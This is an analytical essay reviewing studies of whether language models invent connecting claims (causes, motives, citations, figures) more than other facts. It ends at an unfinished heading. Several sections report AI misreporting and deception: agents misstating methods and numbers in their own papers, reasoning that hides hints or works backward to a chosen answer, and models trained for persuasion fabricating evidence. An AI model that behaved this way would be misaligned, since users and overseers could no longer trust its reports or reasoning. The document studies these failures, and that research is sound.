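Suppose a summary makes 100 claims and ten are wrong, including four about causes or motives. Whether errors cluster in claims about causes and motives depends on how many of them the summary makes. If it makes 40, then 10 percent of them are wrong, the same rate as among the other 60 claims. If it makes only 10, then 40 percent of them are wrong, compared with under 7 percent of the other claims.

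More generally, let $s$ be the share of all errors that are connecting claims, and $c$ the share of all claims that are connecting claims. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{connecting})}{P(F \mid \text{other})} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{c/(1-c)}$$

where $F$ again means that a claim is false. A ratio above 1 means that errors cluster in the links. In the example $s$ is 0.4 both times, but the ratio is 1 when $c$ is 0.4 and 6 when $c$ is 0.1.

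Almost no study reports $c$. Annotators usually sort the errors into types but leave the correct statements unsorted. Automatic detectors don't supply the number either, because many look for invented things rather than invented relationships. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, presents a method for flagging fabricated names, dates and citations. Its core limitation, according to the paper, is that many factual errors are relational, meaning they assert a false relationship between real things. If a biography falsely says that the flood drove Ana Ruiz into politics, but both the flood and her campaign happened, the detector has no made-up name to find.

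The comparison also has to control for how much the model knows. Summaries help because the source is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. However, a source may still give every date and leave out the reasons.

### Do false replies read more like stories?

Sui and colleagues make the most direct claim that storytelling and fabrication are connected, proposing a "narrative impulse." To test it, they trained a small language model on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories. The model estimates the probability that a text is a story, which they call the text's narrativity. They used it to score replies from three collections of dialogues.

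| Dataset | Source of the false replies | Narrativity, false | Narrativity, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | people and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The false replies score higher in every row, and in the first two the gap is a little more than half a standard deviation. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, so that row is evidence about people. Its truthful group also includes replies that annotators had labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", such as "That's interesting, tell me more", which can contain neither false claims nor a story.

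HaluEval is the only one of the three in which a modern chat model produced all the false replies, and it has by far the smallest gap, about a ninth of a standard deviation. The median is 0.669 for false replies and 0.664 for truthful ones, but at the 75th percentile the truthful replies score higher (0.768 against 0.759). ChatGPT's false replies were deliberate fakes, written to look plausible. If they read slightly more like stories, that may only reflect how ChatGPT writes when its text is meant to convince.

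Narrativity is also a weak predictor of which replies contain hallucinations. In a regression on FaithDial and BEGIN, its coefficient was 0.631, so a reply that scores 0.1 higher on narrativity has only about 6.5 percent higher odds of containing a hallucination.

Sui and colleagues also report that more story-like replies are more coherent, as measured by a separate model trained to detect incoherent dialogue. With 65,287 replies, the relationship is statistically significant, but its pseudo R² is only 0.004, where 0 would mean that knowing how story-like a reply is didn't help predict its coherence. The regression also covers true and false replies together, so it can't show that the false ones are more coherent.

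Even a large gap would not be enough to show that fabricated details gather where a story needs connecting. Each score applies to a whole reply, so we can't tell from a high score whether the false part is a cause, a name or a date. The replies are also short turns in a conversation, with few events to connect.

### Wrong links in older summaries

Summaries are a better place to look, since they have to join events. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) has a separate category for discourse-link errors, which are mistakes in how several statements connect, such as a false cause or a wrong order. In one example, an article explains that scientists had to sequence the DNA of the Ebola virus, then identify possible vaccines, and finally show successful trials. The faulty summary puts the trials before the sequencing. Like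 the false summaries in MontageLie, it presents real events in the wrong order.

Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers check each sentence of 2,250 news summaries for errors. The summaries were written by systems that predate today's chat models. The CNN/DM dataset, whose summaries average three sentences, supplied 1,250 of them, and XSum, whose summaries are a single sentence, supplied 1,000. On CNN/DM, 43 percent of summaries contained an error. The most common were wrong entities, such as the wrong person or organisation, and coreference errors, in which a word like "they" refers to the wrong thing or to nothing.

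Discourse-link and coreference errors made up a larger share of the errors in BERTSum and BART, two systems pretrained on large amounts of general text, than in the other systems. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that pretraining had reduced errors within single statements, but that connecting statements remained a challenge. This fits the coherence account, but the share could also be larger only because other errors, such as wrong names, became less common.

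XSum had no discourse-link errors. The category covers links between statements, and Pagnoni and colleagues explain that a one-sentence summary has no such links. But a single sentence can contain a false "because", and annotators who found one would have had to put it in another category.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, used the same categories but found so few wrong links that they merged them with coreference and grammatical errors in a group called "other". For the summariser T5, two annotators found an average of 103.5 errors in their sample of XSum summaries, of which 1.0 belonged to this group, and 30 in their CNN/DM sample, of which 0.5 belonged to it. Almost all the CNN/DM errors concerned entities or circumstances such as times and numbers.

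The two studies are hard to reconcile. Coreference errors were among the most frequent on CNN/DM in the first and nearly absent in the second. T5 may have been better at pronouns, but the annotators may also have classified errors differently. Even when all three of Pagnoni and colleagues' workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement about the type of error was only moderate.

Wu and colleagues found that only 1.7 percent of T5's errors were in how it linked statements, although it had to write several sentences about one event. At face value this counts against the coherence account, but a low share of errors is as hard to interpret as a high one, because both depend on how many links the model wrote. Summarisers trained on CNN/DM tend to stay close to the article, and Pagnoni and colleagues mention one that often copied whole sentences. A summary of three copied sentences contains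 few links of its own, so it can't get many wrong. If links were only 1 percent of T5's claims, a 1.7 percent share of the errors would mean that links were wrong more often than other claims. But that share amounts to only half an error, so any such comparison is very uncertain.

### "Their son"

Large language models write more freely than T5 and make different mistakes. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examines summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and by Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model. Two linguists marked every passage that the conversation contradicted or did not support, and one of the researchers sorted the errors by type.

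In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. She says she can't because she is working late too, and points out that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is a reasonable guess, but neither of them says it. Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, a conclusion that fits the indirect evidence but has no direct support. Such inferences made up about 38 percent of the language models' errors, compared with 1 percent of BART's.

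The newer models make more guesses of this sort, and the rise in share can't be explained only by other errors disappearing. Inferences made up one in every 100 BART errors. For that one to become 38 percent of the total, the other 99 would have to shrink to fewer than two. Errors did not fall nearly that far. About 23 percent of GPT-4's summaries still contained an error, and Alpaca's summaries contained errors more often than BART's did.

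The 38 percent still can't be turned into an error rate, because a circumstantial inference lacks direct support by definition. If Greg had said "our son", the same words in the summary would have been correct and would not have been in the category. To get a rate, someone would have to count all the relationships the summaries mention, including the correct ones.

Whether "their son" is a connecting claim is also debatable. It helps explain why both adults are responsible for collecting Johnny, and the summary has to introduce him somehow. But it states no cause, motive or sequence, and "Johnny has to be picked up from kindergarten" would have been clear enough.

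The second example has even less to do with coherence. Peyton complains that she has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. "Honey" would suit a wife equally well, and the summary's sentence would be just as coherent without mentioning a family tie.

The language models filled in background more often than the older systems did, but the mistakes that most resemble wrong links made up a smaller share of their errors. Ferracane and colleagues' category of logical errors, which includes putting events in the wrong order, accounted for 17 percent of the language models' errors and more than half of the older systems'.

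How much such guesses matter depends on the setting. Ferracane and colleagues think that inferring a family tie may be fair in casual conversation, but that inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar would be more serious in a summary of a medical appointment.

### Explaining a bad day

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing different kinds of claim within the same text. The researchers asked three models to explain unusual days in the lives of American college students, using phone data on activity, sleep and mood from three earlier research projects. A day counted as unusual if a student scored at least one standard deviation below their own recent average. For each of 829 such days, the models saw data from a three-day window ending that day.

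The researchers varied how much evidence the models received. The smallest amount covered only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest also included context such as location or the academic calendar. In an open prompt, the researchers asked what might have caused the unusual day, and in a bounded one they told the model to keep to the evidence, mention missing data and separate observation from inference. Three models produced 14,922 explanations in total.

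Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about ways each explanation might go beyond the evidence. The table gives the share of "yes" answers under the open prompt, with the lowest and highest averages among the three datasets.

| Type of question | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Unsupported causes | 0.295–0.394 |
| Too much confidence | 0.232–0.263 |
| Unsupported diagnoses or inner states | 0.167–0.220 |
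| Ignoring missing data | 0.017–0.035 |
| Wrong order or timing | almost 0 |

The models usually described the student's unusual day correctly, then attributed it to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal. These explanations may have been right, but the data did not establish them.

This is weaker support for the coherence account than it seems, because the open prompt asked for a cause. A model had to state one or admit that it didn't know, so a count of unsupported causes partly measures how often models comply with a request that the data can't satisfy. Models could evidently write explanations with far fewer invented causes. When the bounded prompt removed some of the pressure to name one, the overall score fell by 37 to 42 percent, depending on the dataset. For GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, it fell by about 60 percent.

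The near absence of timing errors is more informative. Sequence is also a kind of connection, and a story about a bad day needs it as much as it needs a cause. The models got the sequence right because the dates were in the prompt, so the errors occurred in the one kind of link the models had no information about. We could revise the coherence account so that models invent links only when they lack them, but we would expect the same pattern if the models were running out of facts or just guessing.

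More evidence did not reliably help. As the models saw more, the overall score fell in two datasets and stayed at about 0.17 in the third, StudentLife, the one that included the students' own classes and deadlines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details give a model more material for a plausible story without showing what actually caused the bad day. Human confabulation also tends to draw on familiar material.

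Each figure is a share of questions about a whole explanation, not an error rate for individual claims, so a single sentence blaming a bad night on exam stress could lead to a "yes" on all three causal questions. None of the 16 questions covers whether the model correctly reported an ordinary reading, such as the hours of sleep. The human check doesn't show that the judge model applied the questions correctly. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations and agreed on 86 percent of the individual answers, which shows only that people can apply the questions fairly consistently.

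### Guessing a missing event

Another way to study invented connections is to remove part of a true story and see what a model puts in its place. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) did this with the lives of 156 little-known people from an archive of Black writing and thought. The title adapts "critical fabulation", the historian Saidiya Hartman's term for using careful storytelling to address what archives leave out about enslaved and marginalised people. The researchers hope models could help historians propose what might have happened.

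OpenAI's o3 first turned the archive's documents into timelines of one-sentence event summaries, typically six events per person. Specialists in African American studies checked 30 timelines and found 98.3 percent of the summaries correct. The researchers then hid one event at a time and asked other models to reconstruct it from the other events and the period when it took place. An answer counted as correct if a program that compares stories rated it as similar enough to the original.

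Most models restored fewer than half of the events. The best, GPT-5-chat, reached 59.7 percent with a prompt designed to encourage creative answers and a hint about the type of event. Success varied with the kind of event:

| Kind of event | Correct |
|---|---|
| Roles | 44.8% |
| Relationships | 41.4% |
| Actions | 37.8% |
| Observations | 36.2% |
| Inner states, opinions and changes of view | 24.9% |

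These are true rates, because each type has its own total. The researchers also controlled unusually well for knowledge by searching the public training data of one family of models, OLMo 2, and keeping only people whose names seldom or never appeared in it. An OLMo 2 model therefore couldn't do better on roles merely because it had read more about them. This is less certain for the other models, whose training data is not public.

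Of the categories in the table, inner states are the closest to motives. The models got them wrong 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for roles. If a biographer lets a model guess, it is more likely to be wrong about what someone thought than about what job they had.

Only some hidden opinions connect events, as when a disappointment leads someone to leave a political party. Sui and colleagues suggest that models fail on inner states because the neighbouring events give few clues to them. If the opinions had mainly linked those events, they should have been easier to infer. The scoring may also favour roles, since there are far fewer ways to write that someone became a teacher than to describe what she believed.

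Above all, the instructions required the models to fill the gap, so the experiment measures how often a guess is right, not how often a model would guess on its own. A model writing a full biography could leave the opinion out.

Models also did worse on later events, restoring 45 percent of those at the beginning of the timeline, 38 percent in the middle and 34 percent at the end. If the difficulty lay in connecting an event to what came before and after it, the middle should have been the hardest.

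Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, also found that models filled gaps in the middle of a text about as well as gaps at either end. They created 9,142 gaps by removing one to three sentences from short stories, news articles and Wikipedia entries, then had 20 open models fill them. GPT-4.1-mini scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, coherence and faithfulness to the surrounding text. With moderately detailed instructions, the average score was 3.80 for gaps at the opening, 3.82 in the middle and 3.78 at the end. Asking ten of the larger models to work out the causal relationships before filling the gaps made almost no difference; their average was 3.81.

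Length mattered much more. In stories of five or six sentences, 10 to 16 percent of attempts scored below 2 in the worst combinations of position and gap size. In texts of 20 or more sentences, fewer than 2 percent did. Models seem to fail when they have little context, wherever the gap is.

A high score here doesn't mean that the sentence is true. The judge could penalise claims that the surrounding text didn't support, but it mainly assessed how well the new passage fitted. Hossain and colleagues also compared each attempt with the missing original, using five automatic measures of similarity. The correlations between these measures and the judge's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.14, where 1 would mean that the two always ranked attempts in the same order. How well a passage fits is therefore a poor guide to whether it matches what the author wrote. The correlations are low partly because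 some of the measures mostly count shared words, so they give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently. Even so, a reader who has only the finished text would, much like the judge, mainly be able to assess how well a passage fits.

Hossain and colleagues did not record whether each missing sentence gave a cause, a motive or a description. Adding those labels and checking the Wikipedia and news passages against the originals could provide the comparison needed to test the coherence account.

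### Contradicting an earlier fact

Some studies of long stories report that errors gather in the middle, but these errors are contradictions, such as a character whose eyes are blue in one chapter and brown in another. Contradictions make a story less coherent, so they aren't evidence that models invent details to connect a plot. An invented motive does make a story more coherent, and it would be an error in a factual account, but fiction writers are supposed to make up motives.

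*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark for such contradictions with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A program based on OpenAI's o4-mini checks each story for pairs of conflicting passages and quotes them as evidence. In one example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

The best model, GPT-5 with reasoning, made 0.113 detected errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Several older or smaller models made more than ten times as many per word. Most of the errors concerned facts and details or the timeline and plot. The plot category includes "causeless effects", events that happen for no reason given in the story. These errors are almost the opposite of what the coherence account describes, because the model failed to supply a cause that the story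 needed.

Li and colleagues report that contradictions mostly fall between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story, but of their seven types of error, only contradictions about dates (48.9 percent) and quantities (40.6 percent) fall inside that range on average. Geographical errors average 39.2 percent, confusions of names 34.4 percent, and slips in narrative perspective 12.2 percent.

A contradiction also needs an earlier fact to contradict, so it can hardly come at the very start. If the two conflicting passages were placed at random, the later one would fall on average two thirds of the way through. Nearly all of the reported averages are well short of that, so the contradictions come earlier than they would by chance. These figures give no evidence of a special difficulty in connecting the middle of a plot.

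Part of the pattern could come from how the program detects errors. When another model planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the program found 55 percent of them, while two professional novelists found 17 percent. But if the program catches errors more reliably in the opening of a long story than in the rest, its results will overstate the share that occur early.

Passages with errors also had higher entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Their average entropy was 12 percent higher than that of the whole story in one of the two Qwen models tested, and 19 percent higher in the other. Li and colleagues take this to mean that models make mistakes when they are uncertain. That is plausible, but contradictions often involve names, numbers and places, where many continuations are possible even when the model makes no mistake. A fairer comparison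 would use correct passages with just as many names and numbers.

A more directly relevant result compares prompts that gave the beginning and end of a story, leaving the model to write the middle, with prompts that gave only a minimal setup. For most models, the minimal prompts produced more contradictions per word, even though fixed endpoints should make connecting harder, since every event has to lead to a conclusion set in advance. The given beginning and end also supply facts that the model would otherwise have to make up and keep track of, and this seems to have outweighed the added difficulty of connecting them.

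Models are not especially good at noticing contradictions either. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of coherent and incoherent stories and found that models' ratings did not reliably separate the two. Models were more sensitive to an event that clashed with its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to one that clashed with a character, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. The researchers suggest that models rely more on what is typical in the world than on what the story has established. If so, a model would be less likely to reject a false motive that was common.

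## Do reports and arguments invent the support they lack?

In a report or argument, most connecting claims are evidence for the conclusion, such as a figure, method, citation or step of reasoning. Language models do invent such evidence, but when researchers trace the numbers and citations in AI-written papers, they often find a real number or source attached to a claim it doesn't support.

### A taxonomy of failed reports

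A deep research agent is a program in which a language model searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report. The OPPO AI Agent Team sorted the failures of such agents into 14 categories in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025).

The team collected about 1,000 reports. They used five language models from different companies to identify and name failures in records of the agents' work. The team merged overlapping names until 51 concepts remained, then grouped these into categories over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records and discussed their disagreements.

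The largest category, at 18.95 percent of all failures, is "strategic content fabrication". It covers methods, data, references and case histories that sound scholarly but have no basis. The next largest, at 16.30 percent, is failure to gather enough outside information.

The printed example is an essay by the model Kimi K2 on three investors, including Duan Yongping. The prompt asked for about 1,500 words with "authoritative empirical data support". According to the essay, Duan's family fund had an audited return of 30.2 percent a year from 2003 to 2023, and he built a $60 million position in Apple within six weeks. The OPPO team says such figures are probably invented, because a private investor's results are generally not public.

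These figures are connecting claims, since they support the essay's account of how Duan invests. But "his fund did very well" would have made the same connection. The decimal point and the word "audited" answer the request for authoritative data but don't make the essay more coherent.

Some of the tasks ask for things an agent can't do, such as interviewing five to eight industry experts, so some inventions may only show that the model complied, as with the prompt about a student's bad day. Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters on corrosion inhibitors, could not reach the publication databases it needed, and filled every chapter anyway. The agent AFM avoided inventing a ranking of research groups by explaining how to make one without naming any groups, but the taxonomy counts that response as a failure too.

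### Is "strategic" the right word?

The word implies a purpose, and the study has little evidence of one. The team did not compare what an agent had found with what it wrote, or vary the agent's incentives. The explanations come from reading the output. In a printed sample of the failure analyses that guided the coding, Gemini 2.5 Pro attributes the failure to a prompt that demanded depth. That is plausible, but testing it would require asking for the same report with a less demanding prompt.

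The sample also casts doubt on the labels. Gemini labels two statements about add-ons for the note-taking program Obsidian, both dated July 2025, as "entirely false future events", although the taxonomy appeared that December. It also lists an Obsidian feature called Bases as fabricated, but Obsidian released a feature of that name in 2025. Gemini's training data had presumably ended earlier. An agent that found recent facts online could therefore be marked as having invented them.

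Human experts agreed closely with an automated judge on reports from two agents, but the published figures cover only three broad groups of failure: reasoning, retrieval and generation. They don't show how reliably the experts or the judge identified fabrication.

Fabrication tended to occur with poor retrieval, so agents seem to have invented more when they had found less. The coherence and facts exhaustion explanations both predict this.

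### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, could check reported numbers against the experiment files. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences, ran experiments and wrote papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions and set aside 45 that were not results. They sorted the remaining 211 as follows.

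| Label | What the agent's files contain | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | the value, for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | the value, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | no entry that supports the value | 6 |

About a quarter of the numbers were unsupported, and 89 percent of those had a wrong source. Weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers lowers the 89 percent to 81 percent. In one case, an agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the figure belonged to the baseline, the simpler method that the proposed one was meant to beat. Some of the six numbers in the last row were quotations from earlier literature, and others were probably calculated during writing and never saved, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't call any of the six fabricated.

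The coherence account predicts that a model will make up a result when a paper's argument needs one and no experiment has supplied it. The need for coherence can't explain why an agent reports the wrong number when the right one is in its files, since the right number would have fitted the sentence equally well. A defender of the account could reply that the wrong number sometimes makes a better case for the paper. Counting how often the errors favour the paper's conclusion would test this.

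The split is less certain than it looks because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers slightly altered real claims to make them false, 88 percent of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and annotators could have labelled it "wrong source". For example, one paper gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the matching entry recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The baseline's fidelity is better evidence of a mix-up because it measures the same quantity. Matches with unrelated entries were rare, so misattribution is probably the more common error, but 47 to 6 may overstate the difference.

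Descriptions of methods were wrong more often than numbers were. Papers failed 52 percent of the judge's checks on whether they matched their code, and 38 percent of its checks on whether their numbers were traceable. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, and a third described an "identical schedule" for runs whose schedules differed. All three errors make the work sound tidier than it was, so they fit the coherence account better than a misplaced decimal would. But they are only examples, and the agents may have been describing what they had planned to do.

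### Citations that exist but don't support the sentence

Audits of citations show a similar pattern. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the cited papers existed for all but one model. But an AI judge found that only 37.4 percent of 4,649 real citations fully supported the claim they accompanied. Another 46.7 percent supported it partly, and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 percent.

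*BizSage* (2026), which introduces a competing research system, reports only five invented references in 20 surveys written by the agent InternAgent-1.5. But about 40 percent of the agent's real references came from unrelated fields.

A citation can also be on topic and still be wrong. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes a report on Chinese law that cites a real appeal judgment for the claim that the court regarded a family's property arrangement as a gift contract. The judgment used the words "gift contract dispute" only to name the type of case.

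Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, attribute many such errors to the way agents search. Search tools typically rank documents by similarity of topic, so a query for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom also returns papers that found no relief, giving the agent a source that looks right. Rasheed and colleagues did not test this argument, but if they are right, unsupported citations can arise before the model begins to connect anything.

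In deep research systems, searcher agents extract or summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested where errors enter by comparing each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of these were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator's unsupported statements therefore made up about a quarter of all the errors in the final reports.

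Another comparison comes closer to testing the coherence account. Errors appeared in 3.8 percent of the passages that AI-Q's searcher copied from a single document and in 62.0 percent of the sentences in its summaries of several documents. This gap fits the coherence account, since combining documents requires connecting them, but copying is also easier than summarising, and the higher figure includes missing and incomplete citations. Summaries of single documents had error rates of 0.9 percent in a second system and 14.9 percent in a third, which suggests that summarising alone isn't the main problem, though those systems use different models. A cleaner test would have one model summarise the same documents first separately and then together.

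Rates from different audits aren't comparable. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), showing the checker only the start of a cited passage raises the apparent share of unsupported claims severalfold. In an early audit of AI search engines, described in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), 51.5 percent of cited statements had full support. The lower figure in *OpenBioRQ* doesn't mean that citations have become worse. Checkers can also err, as DeepFact's specialists did.

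### Reasoning towards an answer already chosen

Giving a model the conclusion and watching how it gets there tests the need for connection more directly. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If $a_0$ is the model's answer without a hint and $a_h$ its answer when the hint favours option $h$, they call the reasoning "motivated" when

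$$a_0 \neq h \quad \text{and} \quad a_h = h.$$

The model changed its answer to match the hint. Some hints were an expert's opinion, and others were a formatting tag that marked one option as correct. The third kind presented an option as the model's own earlier answer, with a request to explain its reasoning. This kind produced the most motivated responses and is also closest to the situation the coherence account describes, because the text already has a conclusion but lacks support for it.

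The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions. Plausible steps to a wrong answer may be harder to construct in algebra, but the models may also have had higher confidence in their algebra answers.

Following a hint can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence, but the reasoning becomes misleading when it leaves the hint out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they disclosed it less than 20 percent of the time.

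A model can leave out its real reason without inventing another, but some models do invent one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced the internal computation of a model that had been given a hint that the answer was 4. The model invented a link, as with Henry's adopted children, by working backwards from the hint and writing the intermediate value 0.8 because it leads to 4.

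*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes cruder versions. In one, a model asked to reconstruct how a student had reached a wrong answer solved the problem correctly, got 18, and then changed the calculation without justification to reach the required 36. The prompt specified that answer, so the example shows what a model does when instructed to reach a given result. The reconstruction wasn't coherent either, because no real misunderstanding would lead a student through those steps.

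Models can also support opposite conclusions with the same true facts. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions and showed them documents that gave wrong answers. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The two chains of thought in these cases had an average similarity of 0.784, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer twice and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

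In one such case, a document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet and taught guitar. When it partly accepted the document, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. This connecting claim was a guess, but the model presented it only as a possibility. After-the-fact reasoning is therefore weak evidence of fabricated detail unless someone checks the individual steps.

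According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that models also write contradictory justifications on ordinary prompts, without a planted hint, because they lean towards "yes" or "no". In *TuringSpace* (2026), models working on visual puzzles made up evidence to defend their own early misreadings.

Models explain mechanisms more accurately when the relevant facts are available. In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiments, where the real mechanism was hard to observe, working changes were more common than correct explanations by 31 percentage points. When the models tuned the settings of a learning program, where more of the process was observable, correct explanations were more common by 30 points. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a model asked for a mechanism usually gives the true one if it is observable.

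### When every link has to pass a check

A mathematical proof depends on the connections between its statements more than a biography or a business report does. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that it follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The check fails if the author cites a theorem that doesn't exist or doesn't give the claimed result. An author who can't fill a gap can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete, whereas a research report has no such warning for a missing interview.

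When a model proposes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Finished proofs show that false steps can be removed, but not how often models produce them. The checker also doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches its description in the accompanying text. A model could present a valid proof of a weak theorem as proof of a stronger one, just as a report can put a genuine figure in the wrong place.

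Checking claims during training can also lead a model to fabricate fewer of them. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) measured the share of fabricated claims in one model's reasoning about molecules. It was 34.7 percent in the original model and 22.1 percent after training on examples. Further training that rewarded only correct answers left it at 22.6 percent. When the reward also depended on the claims in the reasoning, the share fell to 4.3 percent.

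The reasoning stayed about the same length, so most of the fabricated claims had not been needed to get from the question to the answer. This is evidence against a strong version of the coherence account, in which the need for a connected text forces the model to invent. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which a model may invent links when nothing penalises it for doing so. Claims about a molecule's structure are also much easier to check than claims about a politician's motives.

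### Coherence, genre or reward?

Imitation of a genre explains the most elaborate inventions in reports better than a need for coherence does. Investment analyses contain audited returns to one decimal place, and academic papers contain interviews and long reference lists. Training on these forms, or a prompt that spells them out, can lead a model to produce such items even where the argument would hold without them. The need for coherence better explains the invented 0.8, because the calculation could not have reached 4 without it.

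Rewarding a model for persuasion can make it invent more, even when the genre and the need for coherence stay the same. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. A second model acted as a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The researchers then trained the prosecutors mainly to raise that probability. When the juror was sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In an 1804 murder case that arose from a ghost scare, one fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

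The count of fabricated claims is per trial, so longer arguments may explain part of the rise. But the prosecutors had to connect the same kind of evidence to the same verdict before and after training, so the need for coherence can't explain most of the rise. It could still explain the one fabricated claim per trial that they made before training.

Invented numbers can make a source more influential even if they make no sense. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that adding impossible statistics to a source increased its influence on model readers about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. Training that uses such models as judges could therefore reward a report for looking thorough.

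An experiment could separate the effects of genre and coherence by asking a model for two reports. The first prompt would supply all the evidence the conclusion needs and require 30 references. The second would omit one step of the argument and require no particular format. The first report should contain more fabricated support if models invent it mainly because the genre calls for it, and the second should contain more if they invent it because the argument is incomplete.

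## Why do longer texts contain more errors?

Longer texts contain more errors partly because they make more claims, each of which can be wrong. But the share of claims that are wrong usually rises with length as well. One explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that a model starts with its most reliable facts and has to guess once they run low. A rival explanation, close to the coherence account, is that a model keeps adding details because a complete text seems to need them.

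### How far accuracy falls

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. About 94.5 percent of the claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share of correct claims fell only from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500.

These averages make the decline look more gradual than it probably was. Suppose that claims grow in proportion to words, and that a longer biography starts with much the same material as a shorter one. The second hundred words were then about 89.9 percent correct, since the average of 94.5 and 89.9 is 92.2. The 300 words after that come out almost the same:

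$$\frac{5 \times 90.5 - 2 \times 92.2}{3} \approx 89.4$$

By this estimate, the opening of a biography is unusually accurate, and the error rate is nearly constant after that. Biographies tend to open with a name, a profession and a date of birth, which are easy to get right. In another experiment in the same paper, 97.1 percent of the claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with 90.8 percent in the rest of the biography.

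Measuring only whether a text contains any error exaggerates the effect of length. If each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of being false, a text with 10 claims has a 40 percent chance of containing an error and a text with 50 claims has a 92 percent chance, although the error rate per claim is the same. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, responses with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters and those without one averaged 402. A constant error rate per claim could produce a gap like that.

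The two ways of counting can give very different results. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, describe a method that compares how likely each sentence of an image caption is given the picture and given a blank input. It cuts off the caption at the first sentence that the picture doesn't make sufficiently more likely. With the model LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that named an object missing from the picture fell from 21.9 to 10.9 percent, while the share of all object mentions that were wrong fell only from 7.1 to 5.8 percent.

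### Do errors pile up at the end?

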